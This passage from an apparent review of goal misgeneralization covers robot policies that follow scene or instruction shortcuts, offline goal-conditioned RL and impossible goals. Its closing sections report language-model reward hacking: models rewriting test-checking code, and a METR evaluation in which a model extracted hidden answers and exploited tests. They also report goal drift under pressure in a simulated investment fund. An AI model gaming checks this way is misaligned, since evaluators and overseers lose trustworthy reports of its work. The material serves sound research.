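Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished these possibilities by changing the instruction so that each one would send the robot to a different place. For example, in a scene from the butter task, the new instruction might be to pick up the soup. A robot that follows the scene would go to the butter. A robot that remembers a place would go to where the soup stood in the soup task's demonstrations, whatever is there now. A robot that looks for the soup would go to where it stands in this scene.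 The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, because a robot can reach for the right object and still drop it. They tested six models in five scenes from the Object suite.

| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
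| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models took the scene shortcut. The three π models, from the company Physical Intelligence, mostly took the instruction shortcut, in which the instruction determined which remembered place the arm went to. Across all six models and 1,000 episodes, the gripper closed on the requested object twice.

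The instruction shortcut may also explain why π0.5's success varied so much across Hou and Zhao's new requests. A robot that goes to a remembered place will succeed whenever the newly requested object happens to be there. Hou and Zhao's own explanation is that the successful requests happened to match patterns from training.

The same model can take different shortcuts in different tests. With crossed camera angles, π0 took the scene shortcut in 99% of episodes, but when Zhang and colleagues requested a different object, it never went to the place of the scene's usual task. SmolVLA showed the opposite pattern. The training data probably account for much of this. Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two tasks that could always be distinguished by camera angle. The π0 that Zhang and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned on all of LIBERO, including Goal, where the scene cannot identify the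 task and the model has to use the instruction. It learned to use instructions from this training without learning to connect them to objects in the image.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped the positions of the requested object and another object while keeping the instruction the same. Five of the models went to the requested object's training position in 796 of 800 episodes and never reached the object. π0.5 went to the training position in 121 of 200 episodes but reached the moved object in 42, which suggests that it had some ability to find the object by name.

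Success also depends on how far the object has moved. In a separate test on Goal scenes, the researchers moved three objects to new places and left their usual places empty. π0.5 reached the object every time it had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of the time when it had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of the time when it had moved further. π0 reached it 42.5% of the time in the first range and never in the other two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the arm heads for the remembered place and uses nearby visual cues to adjust its final approach. If so, a robot could pass a test with small displacements without locating the object at the start.

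### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 might reach few moved objects because it doesn't locate them, because it locates them but doesn't use this information, or because something else overrides it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues intervened inside the network.

A VLA divides its input into *tokens*, which are small patches of an image and pieces of words. Its layers use *attention*, which lets each token collect information from others. In π0.5, an instruction can influence the movement through two pathways. On the *grounding pathway*, image tokens collect information from the instruction, and the tokens that produce the movement then collect it from those image tokens. On the *direct pathway*, the movement tokens collect information from the instruction itself. The researchers blocked one pathway at a time and left the images and the instruction unchanged.

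They used the scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. In two of the five tasks, the requested object now stood where a different object had stood in training, so the arm could have reached it by going to a remembered place. They excluded these cases from the count of successful reaches, which left 29 in 200 episodes for the unmodified model.

- With the grounding pathway blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 0 episodes.
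- With the direct pathway blocked, it reached the moved object in 64 episodes, and returns to the training place fell from 119 to 61.
- With both blocked, it reached the moved object in 4.

The first result shows that π0.5 uses what it knows about the object's location, since blocking the grounding pathway would otherwise have changed nothing. The second shows that the direct pathway worked against the grounding pathway, since the arm found the object more often when the direct pathway was blocked. The third shows that the extra reaches depended on the grounding pathway and did not come simply from disrupting the model's habits. A repetition with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches in the unmodified model, 0 with the grounding pathway blocked and 71 with the direct pathway blocked.

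In another test, the scene's task was to pick up the orange juice, but the researchers gave the movement tokens an instruction for a second object and gave the image tokens no instruction. The gripper closed at the place where the second object had been during training in all 50 episodes. It did so in 30 episodes when the movement tokens received no instruction either. On the soup task, however, an instruction for a second object did not have this effect, so the influence of a remembered place varies between objects.

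In the same experiment on π0, however, blocking the direct pathway did not help, and the arm still went to the training place in 198 of 200 episodes. Attention measurements help to explain why. In π0.5, the words that named an object attended to its new position in the image 6.4 times as strongly as to the average patch. In the four other models measured, including π0, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5. π0 therefore appears not to connect the name with the object in the image, while π0.5 does but still usually goes to a remembered place. Behaviour alone would not have revealed this difference, because both models usually return to a remembered place.

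The two pathways are not fully separate. The movement tokens draw on instruction tokens that already contain information from the image, and image tokens could also carry memories of places. Even with the direct pathway blocked, the robot failed to reach the moved object in most episodes. Zhang and colleagues then used the two pathways in a remedy that steers the model without retraining it.

### How a robot can respond to an instruction without pursuing what it names

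π0 is not goal-blind. When the requested object changed, the arm went somewhere else in nearly every episode, and it chose a place that had to do with the request. Someone who tested it only by changing the instruction and watching for a different movement would conclude that it follows instructions. But π0 does not pursue the soup. When the soup moves, the arm still goes to the place that used to have soup in it.

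In every demonstration of the soup task, the soup stood in about the same place, so the training loss could not distinguish a policy that went to the soup from one that went to its usual place. When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0.5's direct pathway in the original scenes, it still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. In the repetition, with the grounding pathway blocked instead, it reached the object in 213 of 250. Either pathway was usually enough, so training did little to favor the one that also works when the object has moved.

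As in the button room, the two shortcuts need different changes to the data. Including several tasks in the same scene counters the scene shortcut, while repeating the same request with the object in different places counters the instruction shortcut.

### Do the results depend on narrow datasets and simulators?

Most of these models had been fine-tuned on small sets of demonstrations, and LIBERO tests them on scenes almost identical to those in training. Models trained this way may well have learned to rely on whatever the scenes had in common. A model trained on more varied data might follow instructions better.

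Zhou and colleagues report that π0.5 had more varied training data than π0. They found that π0.5 succeeded in 38% of Goal episodes with moved objects, where OpenVLA and π0 scored 0. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 could already connect names with objects before its fine-tuning on LIBERO, when it had trained only on general robot data. At the same stage, π0 and π0-FAST had lost this ability, although all three models started from the same backbone.

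Newer models also do much better on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites average success rates of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. But most of LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting, camera position and sensor noise, and the scene still indicates the same task as the instruction, so a policy can do well by recognising scenes more reliably. VLANeXt's developers also chose its design by comparing scores on LIBERO-Plus, so its result partly reflects that selection. π0.5 scored 21.4% on Hou and Zhao's new requests, although its exact fine-tuning may have differed between studies.

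Despite its varied pretraining, π0.5 also followed the camera-angle cue in 100% of crossed episodes after fine-tuning on two tasks. A developer could create the same problem by fine-tuning a capable general model on a few tasks in one workshop.

To test whether varied training data remove the shortcut, Lian and colleagues trained models with and without instructions on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of robot demonstrations in diverse scenes. The training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without. They regard these losses as comparable and take this as a sign that the scene often reveals the task even in such data. However, the gap is not obviously small, since most of it may come from the few images where the robot has to choose a target.

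The image-only model then scored close to 0% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks quite different from the training data. A reasonable training loss therefore doesn't guarantee useful behaviour, but the model could have failed because it had no instruction to follow, because the images were unfamiliar, or both. A standard model with the same architecture, trained with instructions, averaged 55.2% on SimplerEnv. Instructions apparently made a considerable difference there, which is evidence against the view that VLAs in general have learned to ignore them.

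Physical robots can also learn to follow the scene instead of the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to place a cup on a target to its left or right. During training, the colour of the cup matched the instruction, and in a second version a blue towel in the background also accompanied one of the two tasks. When only the colour contradicted the instruction, SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of episodes and never followed the colour instead, while SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in 57.5% and followed the colour in 17.5%. When both cues contradicted the instruction, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cues in every episode and SmolVLA did so in 27.5%. These results suggest that a weak cue may have little effect, but they come from a single training run for each condition, with 100 demonstrations per task.

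### How to test a policy

These experiments suggest a procedure that a developer can apply to a robot policy of their own.

1. Count how many tasks are possible in each test scene. If there is only one, success in that scene is no evidence of instruction following. If there are k, compare the result with 1/k, and confirm with a scripted controller or a human operator that the robot can physically do all of them.
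2. Run the original scenes with the original instructions as a control. Record where the gripper first closes as well as whether the task succeeds, so that a wrong target can be told apart from a clumsy grasp.
3. Leave the instruction blank. If behaviour does not change, the scene was sufficient. If it gets worse, the unfamiliar blank may be to blame, and a copy of the policy trained without instructions gives a cleaner comparison.
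4. List features that went with each task in training, such as the camera angle, the background and the colours of objects. Give each feature together with the instruction for another task, and count how often the robot does the task that the feature suggests.
5. Request a different object in a familiar scene. Choose it so that the object, its place in training and the target of the scene's usual task are in three separate places.
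6. Keep the instruction and move the object, by more than 30 cm where the table allows it. Include trials with another object in its old place and trials with that place empty.
7. Repeat the tests on policies trained with several random seeds, and report each condition separately, since a good average can hide a condition in which the robot always fails.

A robot that goes to the requested object in steps 5 and 6 has passed the test that nearly every model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison failed. However, the result covers only the cues that the tester varied. A policy that ignores the camera angle may still depend on the colour of the table, and no set of tests can cover every feature that accompanied a task in training. Passing with familiar requests also does not show how the policy will respond to an unfamiliar word or an instruction in another language. If the developer uses the results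 to choose between versions of the policy, the next version needs to be tested with new scenes and new pairings, because the old ones influenced which version was chosen.

A robot that pursues the correct target may still carry out the task poorly. Higham and colleagues examined successful episodes under the LIBERO-Plus changes and measured how smoothly and efficiently the arm moved. In one episode, π0.5 was instructed to put a bowl on a plate while viewing the scene from an unfamiliar angle. It dropped the bowl on the way, picked it up again and put it on the plate, and the benchmark recorded a success. The instruction named the bowl and the plate but left the goal of keeping hold of the bowl implicit.

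## What does a goal-conditioned policy do with a goal it has never been given?

Most of the requests in the LIBERO tests involved objects and places that the robots had worked with in training. A deployed policy will also receive goals that appeared in no training episode. Suppose the delivery robot has trained on rooms 10 to 20. Its next goal could be new in four ways, and each requires something different of the policy.

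- A new value: the coordinates in the goal signal lie between two familiar rooms, or beyond the last one. The policy must have learned how the right action varies with the coordinates, and that pattern must still hold at the new point.
- A new combination: the robot knows the lift and knows room 15, but has never travelled from one to the other. It must be able to join pieces of routes that it learned separately.
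- New wording: the order reads "salle douze" instead of "room 12". The network must turn the new words into something that the rest of the policy treats like the old ones.
- An unreachable goal: the order is for room 31 in a building with 30 rooms. The policy needs a way to detect this and a response other than driving around, such as stopping.

The robot's response to a new goal also depends on the form of the goal signal. If the signal for room 21 is a one-hot label, the position for that room was 0 in every training episode. The network multiplied the weights for that position by zero, so training never adjusted them, and the robot's response to the new label depends partly on their random initial values. Coordinates avoid this problem because every room uses the same two inputs.

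### Goals between and beyond the trained ones

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied new goal values in *offline* RL, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself. In the simplest experiment, the agent moves a point on a plane from its current coordinates s to goal coordinates g. The best action is always to move by g − s, up to a maximum step, so an agent that learns this rule can reach any goal. The training data lay mainly on the upper half of a circle, while the test goals lay all around that circle and a larger one.

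Plain imitation generalised well when the data came from a clean expert, but with noisy data it copied the noise and failed. A pessimistic method, which lowers the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data, had a different weakness. Trained on the clean data, its paths stayed in the upper half even when the goal was in the lower half. Weighted imitation did well on every dataset. It maximises

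E [ w(s,a,g′) · log π(a|s,g′) ],

where g′ is a relabelled goal and the weight w is larger for actions that the critic rates highly.

A pessimistic critic assigns low values to actions an offline agent has never tried, which keeps the agent from overrating them. But a goal outside the data may require those actions. Weighted imitation only ranks recorded actions against one another. Its objective does not penalise movements towards the lower half, so the network can extend the rule it learned in the upper half to the lower half.

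Yang and colleagues then built 26 simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand. Nine used familiar conditions, and 17 had an unfamiliar goal, an unfamiliar starting position, or both. Their own method, GOAT, is a form of weighted imitation that gives extra weight to state-goal pairs for which several critics produce different value estimates.

| Method | Type | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
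| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| CQL with relabelling | Pessimistic value learning | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| MSG with relabelling | Pessimistic value learning | 68.5% | 43.1% |
| GCSL | Unweighted imitation | 62.3% | 28.8% |

The weights matter more than imitation itself. Adding a weight for better actions to GCSL raised its success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 28.8% to 53.1%. The averages are weaker evidence against pessimism than they seem, because CQL kept about 68% of its familiar success rate on unfamiliar tasks and WGCSL kept about 70%, so most of the gap between them already existed on familiar tasks. The comparison is clearer on a single task, in which the methods were trained on low targets for a lifted object. CQL reached low targets every time but high ones only 44.6% of the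 time, while GOAT reached low targets 99.8% of the time and high ones 71.9% of the time.

The paper also proves a bound on how far a policy can fall short of an expert on new goals:

shortfall ≤ [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] · (imitation loss + expert gap + d₁ + sampling error).

R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The expert gap measures how far the policy being imitated is from the true expert, and d₁ measures how much the test pairs of state and goal differ from the training pairs. If the two sets don't overlap at all, d₁ is 2 and the right-hand side is larger than the highest return any policy could earn, so the theorem guarantees nothing for goals entirely outside the data. Success on those goals depends on whether the network happens to extend its rule correctly, which is easier on an open plane than in a building with walls.

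GOAT's extra weights favour goals far from the current state, and they raised success on unfamiliar tasks by 4.5 percentage points. But Zhou, Dong and Kao found in 2026 that training more often on distant goals made policies worse at reaching nearby subgoals. The results may differ because the tasks do. If a box has to go far to the left, the first push is to the left, but a finished arrangement of several cubes may not show which cube to move first.

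These success rates do not distinguish capability failures from cases where the policy pursued a wrong goal, such as by pushing the box neatly to a spot familiar from training.

### Familiar states and goals in new pairs

Even a familiar goal can be hard to reach from an unfamiliar starting point. In the box-pushing task, GOAT trained with the box and its target both on the right side of the table, where it succeeded 95.9% of the time. When the box started on the left but the target was still on the right, its success rate fell to 76.0%.

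In other cases the policy has seen both the state and the goal in training, but never together. Suppose the delivery robot has made trips from the lift to room 12 and from the stairs to room 15, and both routes pass the same corner. If hindsight relabelling takes each substitute goal from the same trip as the state, the data never pair the lift with room 15. Value learning can join the routes, because the distance from the lift to room 15 is the distance from the lift to the corner plus the distance from the corner to the room. But the algorithm has to train on the lift and room 15 as a pair, so it must draw some goals from other trips.

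*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent that has learned only from goals within each trajectory may judge a distant but reachable state to be unreachable and choose a riskier alternative. In the paper's experiments, training on a mix that included goals from other episodes of the same task improved distance estimates for faraway goals.

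A robot that follows instructions may be given a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar destination. π0.5 failed every time Hou and Zhao changed only the destination. In related tests, its arm usually went to a remembered place, so many failures on new combinations probably involve a wrong target, not a lack of skill.

### The same goal in another language

*When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han et al., 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO instructions translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French, Spanish, Arabic, Thai, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The table gives each model's success rate in English and its lowest and highest rates in the other nine languages.

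| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, others | π0.5, English | π0.5, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 49.2–64.0% | 97.8% | 67.8–75.4% |
| Object | 98.4% | 73.2–97.8% | 98.8% | 67.8–80.8% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 6.4–15.2% | 97.6% | 11.4–16.8% |
| Long | 94.5% | 65.0–84.4% | 93.4% | 70.8–77.6% |

On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 11.0% success across the nine languages. A policy that ignores the instruction can reach at most 10%, so the translations hardly helped the model select the right task. It succeeded 97.6% of the time on Object in French, but the task there can be inferred from the scene, so this result is not evidence that the model can follow instructions in French.

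The scene does not fully explain these results, though. It also reveals the task in Spatial, where Lian and colleagues' image-only model scored 90.2%, yet OpenVLA-OFT's score fell to between 49.2% and 64.0%. An unfamiliar instruction can apparently disrupt a policy that could have done the task without one. On Object, π0.5 did worse than OpenVLA-OFT in all nine languages. That fits the earlier finding that π0.5 usually used the instruction to select a remembered place, while OpenVLA-OFT followed the scene, because failing to interpret an instruction does more harm to a policy that depends more on it.

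Both models could do these tasks when the instructions were in English, so their arms could make the movements. Dong and colleagues examined 100 failures and identified the first step at which each became unrecoverable. In 53 cases it was the movement to the target, and in 18 it was the grasp. They take this as a sign that the models often failed to connect the instruction with the right object or place. This explanation seems likely, but "failed to reach the target" covers both an arm that moves smoothly to the wrong object and one that wanders.

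### Goals that nothing can achieve

Designers tend to keep impossible goals out of training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a goal to reach a red square when the environment has none. They relabel the environment to match the goal so training remains valid. Hindsight relabelling also excludes impossible goals, since every substitute goal is a state that the agent reached. The policy therefore gets no examples of what to do when a goal is impossible. If none of its actions means "this cannot be done", it still outputs a movement, because its action probabilities always add up to 1.

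*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists several kinds of request that a robot should decline, including requests that name an absent object, defy physical limits, contradict themselves or ask for something that is already the case. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight VLAs on similar problems. They altered LIBERO instructions in 1,413 ways, for example by replacing the named object with one that wasn't in the scene, and compared each run with a run under the original, valid instruction.

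The models often did the original task anyway. π0.5 completed it in 77.2% of runs with an invalid instruction, compared with 94.5% with a valid one. OpenVLA had the lowest rate with invalid instructions, at 22.5%. When the named object or destination was missing, the eight models averaged 64.3%. In the runs where the robot completed the original task, it competently pursued a goal that its instruction no longer stated. A person might sometimes welcome this as a good guess at what they meant, but the robot had no way to check whether the guess was right.

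A failed run is harder to interpret, because the robot may have stopped pursuing the task or may have tried and failed. Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a model succeeded with the valid instruction but not with the altered one. They measured how much closer the gripper came to the original object, as a percentage of how much closer it came in the valid run. The average for each model was between 59% and 74%. The movements were only 13% to 37% weaker than in the valid runs. Many of these robots were still heading for the original object when they failed, which the researchers call Failed Persistence. The robot pursues the wrong goal but doesn't achieve it, so someone who sees only the success rate could mistake the failure for a refusal. The results varied widely between runs, however, so some of the robots may have actually changed course.

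Prompting the models to check whether the task was possible did not reliably help. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the instruction was invalid, but its success rate on valid tasks also fell by 38.8 points.

Another approach is to give the policy an explicit way to decline. *RationalVLA* (2025) adds a special output for rejecting defective instructions. A robot searching a building faces a further difficulty, because it cannot establish from one look that an object is absent. According to *VLN-NF* (2026), false instructions can make navigation agents search indefinitely or mistake a similar object for the target. Simply adding a "not found" action and training by imitation can instead make the agent give up too early.

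### When a planner sets itself an impossible target

Some agents choose their own subgoals. A generator network proposes target states, and a planner selects among them. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that most such agents accept the targets they generate, including impossible ones, without checking them.

Zhao and colleagues studied this in a grid world where the agent has to collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. Some of the target states proposed by the generator could never occur, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others were possible states that the agent could no longer reach. The agent cannot put the sword down, so once it has picked the sword up, it cannot return to any state without it. In an agent called Skipper, about 3% of the generator's proposals were permanently impossible and about 5%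 were impossible from the current state. Even a small share can do harm, because the planner may overrate an impossible target and choose it over all the others.

Their remedy is a separate network that estimates D(s,g), the number of steps the current policy needs to get from state s to target g. It learns from the rule

D(s,g) ← 1 + D(s′,g),

where s′ is the next state. D(s′,g) is 0 if s′ reaches the target, and infinite if the episode ends there without reaching it. For an impossible target, each update adds a step and no update ever starts from 0, so the estimate keeps rising. The network actually learns a probability for each number of steps, and the agent can reject a target that has little chance of being reached in the time allowed.

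The rule resembles Kaelbling's from 1993, but it can only identify impossible targets if they appear in the training data. Half of the training pairs therefore came from within the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the generator's own proposals. With this network, Skipper made fewer plans involving impossible targets and succeeded more often on new grids. A second planning agent also improved. The researchers could calculate the true distances in these small worlds, which is rarely possible elsewhere. Better navigation would not have solved the problem, because an agent could be good at moving around the grid and still pursue a target that did not exist.

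### Asking for a return

A policy can miss a target return even when that return is achievable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how the Decision Transformer, a well-known return-conditioned method, uses such a target. The designer sets the return that the agent should collect, the network chooses an action, and the program subtracts each reward from the target before the next step. The network learns by imitating past data. *RvS* (2021) places this method and imitation with goal states in one framework, since both learn which actions went with a given outcome. Ideally, each target would select a different policy from a family, according to *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026).

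Suppose the agent makes a single choice. Action A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while action B always pays 5. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for what perfect imitation would do with a target return R:

β_R(a|s) = β(a|s) · f(R|s,a) / f(R|s).

Here β(a|s) is how often action a appears in the data for state s, f(R|s,a) is how likely the return R is after that action, and f(R|s) is how likely R is in state s across all actions. Only A can give a return of 10, so a policy with a target of 10 always chooses A and gets 1 on average. With a target of 5, it chooses B and gets 5, five times as much. The result would be the same if A made up only 1% of the data.

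*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) analysed this failure using a similar gambling task and a version of the board game Connect Four. In the Connect Four task, the opponent plays perfectly except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The agent can stack four pieces there and win quickly if the opponent slips, or play well to the end and win for certain. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) found that return-conditioned methods need strong assumptions to recover the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a high target favours actions with a high upper tail of returns over actions with a high average return.

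This failure comes from a misspecified objective. Training rewards the policy for identifying the action that preceded a return of 10, while the designer wanted the action most likely to produce a high return. It is not a capability failure, since the policy may have learned the probabilities in the data exactly and more data would not change its choice. Nor is the situation unfamiliar to the policy. A target of 20 causes a different problem, because no action in the example returns that much and training does not determine what the network does with such a target.

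Later work has proposed fixes and narrowed the criticism. In games, a high return may reflect a weak opponent, so one method labels past actions with the return they would earn against the strongest opponent rather than the return they actually earned. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that these labels are accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

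*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) examines policies that imitate only successful behaviour, and concludes that this is a cautious way to improve a policy, provided that success is aligned with the real objective. In the example, if success means earning anything at all and the data contain A and B equally often, A succeeds a tenth as often as B. The new policy therefore chooses B ten times out of eleven and earns about 4.64 on average, up from 3. The danger is that the policy changes too little. If two actions succeed 50% and 52% of the time, imitating the successes moves an even split only to about 49% and 51%. Reaching a room is a success of this kind, so a delivery robot that imitates its past arrivals will favour the more reliable route, but perhaps only slightly.

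## Does a prompt fix the goal of a language-model agent?

Almost every request to a language-model agent gives it a new goal, at least in its exact wording. The agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions it writes (such as running code or sending an email) and adds the results to the model's input. The model is a policy. Its state is all the text it has received and produced so far, and its action is the next piece of text. The goal signal is the *prompt*, the text that states the task.

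Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, a stage known as pretraining. Many then train it further by RL. A program draws a prompt x from a large collection D, the model writes a response y, and a *grader* computes a reward R(x,y), for example by running tests on the code in y. Training looks for

maximise over π: E_{x∼D} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ R(x,y) ].

This is the usual objective for a goal-conditioned policy, with the prompt in place of the goal.

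The delivery robot's room labels get their meaning only from the reward, but a pretrained language model responds to "sort this list" with something like a sorted list before any grader has scored its output. RL therefore starts from a policy that already uses its goal signal, which makes a goal-blind policy less likely. But if the reward doesn't match what the words mean, training can change how the model responds to a request it could already interpret.

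The robot also receives its goal in a fixed part of its input, whereas a language model receives goals, observations and other people's wishes in a single stream of text. Developers label the *system prompt*, which usually comes from whoever deploys the agent, and *user messages*, which usually come from whoever is using it, but the model still has to learn which sentences state its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, and a user message straight afterwards told it to minimise carbon emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always followed the user.

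### When the grader rewards something else

Suppose the prompt asks for working software and the grader rewards code that passes a set of tests. A program that contains only the expected answers earns the full reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it is the language-model version of the delivery robot that bumps the button outside room 12.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small task to measure reward hacking exactly. The model receives some numbers and has to combine them to reach a target, such as 10 × 3 − 5 to make 25. It writes the expression in one file, a second file contains the test, and it can edit both. The training reward is 1 if the test passes, plus a small component for correct formatting. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, and the main runs used it only for measurement. A response counts as a hack if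 it earns the training reward but not the true one.

Two of the eight models that went straight into RL learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including hacks, which made up about 1.2% of the data. After the same RL, one of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked over 96% of the puzzles, almost always by replacing the checking code. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked either, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

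The reward was misspecified in all these runs, even those without hacking. It gave full marks to both honest and dishonest solutions, so a model that found some puzzles too hard could earn more by hacking. Whether a model discovered this depended partly on what it had learned before RL began. A training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a grader is sound.

The hacking also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that was not part of the RL training. Before any of this training, 3% of the solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests were hacks. Afterwards the figure was 38%. The method had changed, since the model now copied expected answers from the visible tests instead of replacing the checking code. (Another language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.)

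This happened out of distribution, but it is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training reward was wrong. Training rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, and the model continued to do so. Khalifa and colleagues' experiments with a corrected reward support this diagnosis. When they subtracted a penalty for hacks during RL, the hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty grew, even though a hack still earned a quarter of the full reward under the largest penalty.

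### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Reward hacking also affects measurements of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

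METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent program. METR's estimate for the model depends on how it counts the cheating.

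| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure may be too low, because a run in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. The highest figure measures how well the model obtains a passing score, which is a different goal from the one in the prompt. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR writes that this did not change its conclusions.

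Nothing in METR's test trained the model, so the results show what the model pursued without showing why. If OpenAI's graders gave high scores to similar exploits in training, the reward was misspecified. If those graders were sound, and passing the tests always coincided with doing the task, then the model could have learned to pursue the score as CoinRun agents learned to run right. That would be goal misgeneralization. METR's data fit both explanations, and several checks could help to separate them:

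- Run the exploits through the graders from training. A high score would point to misspecification.
- Train a copy of the model in environments without loopholes, then test it in environments with them. If the copy still cheats, rewards for cheating in RL cannot be the whole cause, although it may have picked up the habit in pretraining.
- State in the prompt that the particular exploit is off limits. If the cheating stops, the original prompt may not have made the intended task clear.

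The last check matters because METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Agents also exceed their authorisation in ways other than cheating on tests. For example, the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get around restrictions.

### Goal drift

An agent may start out pursuing the goal in its prompt and pursue something else a few hours later, which researchers call *goal drift*. The model's weights, and therefore its policy, do not change during the run, so the agent is not learning a new goal the way a maze agent does in training. But its input keeps growing, and the goal makes up less and less of it.

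*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulated investment fund that Menon and colleagues later used. At each three-month step, the agent receives a budget and decides which shares to buy and sell. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and no share serves both goals. The agent then receives emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but contain no instruction to change. For example, an agent told to minimise emissions might receive a pension trustee's complaint about poor returns.

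Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into companies that suit its system goal. The drift score is

GD = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_pressure),

where φ_baseline comes from a run without pressure. An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models over 30 steps, with 20 random seeds.

With a prompt that only stated the goal, all four models drifted. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. In the profit version, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. The messages caused the most drift when they presented the change as helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train into these models. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other, nearly eliminated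 the drift.

The stronger prompt was not enough in another version, where the agent first pursued profit to build up the fund and then had to return to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 *tokens* (short pieces of text) before the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. All the models tended to do worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones.

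### Does the agent change its goal or copy its past?

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and most drift scores fell well below the originals. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

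The evidence for copying is weaker than it looks because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies random text cannot operate its tools, so it gets the score for complete drift even though it is not pursuing profit. This is a capability failure, whereas an agent that keeps buying oil shares may have the wrong goal.

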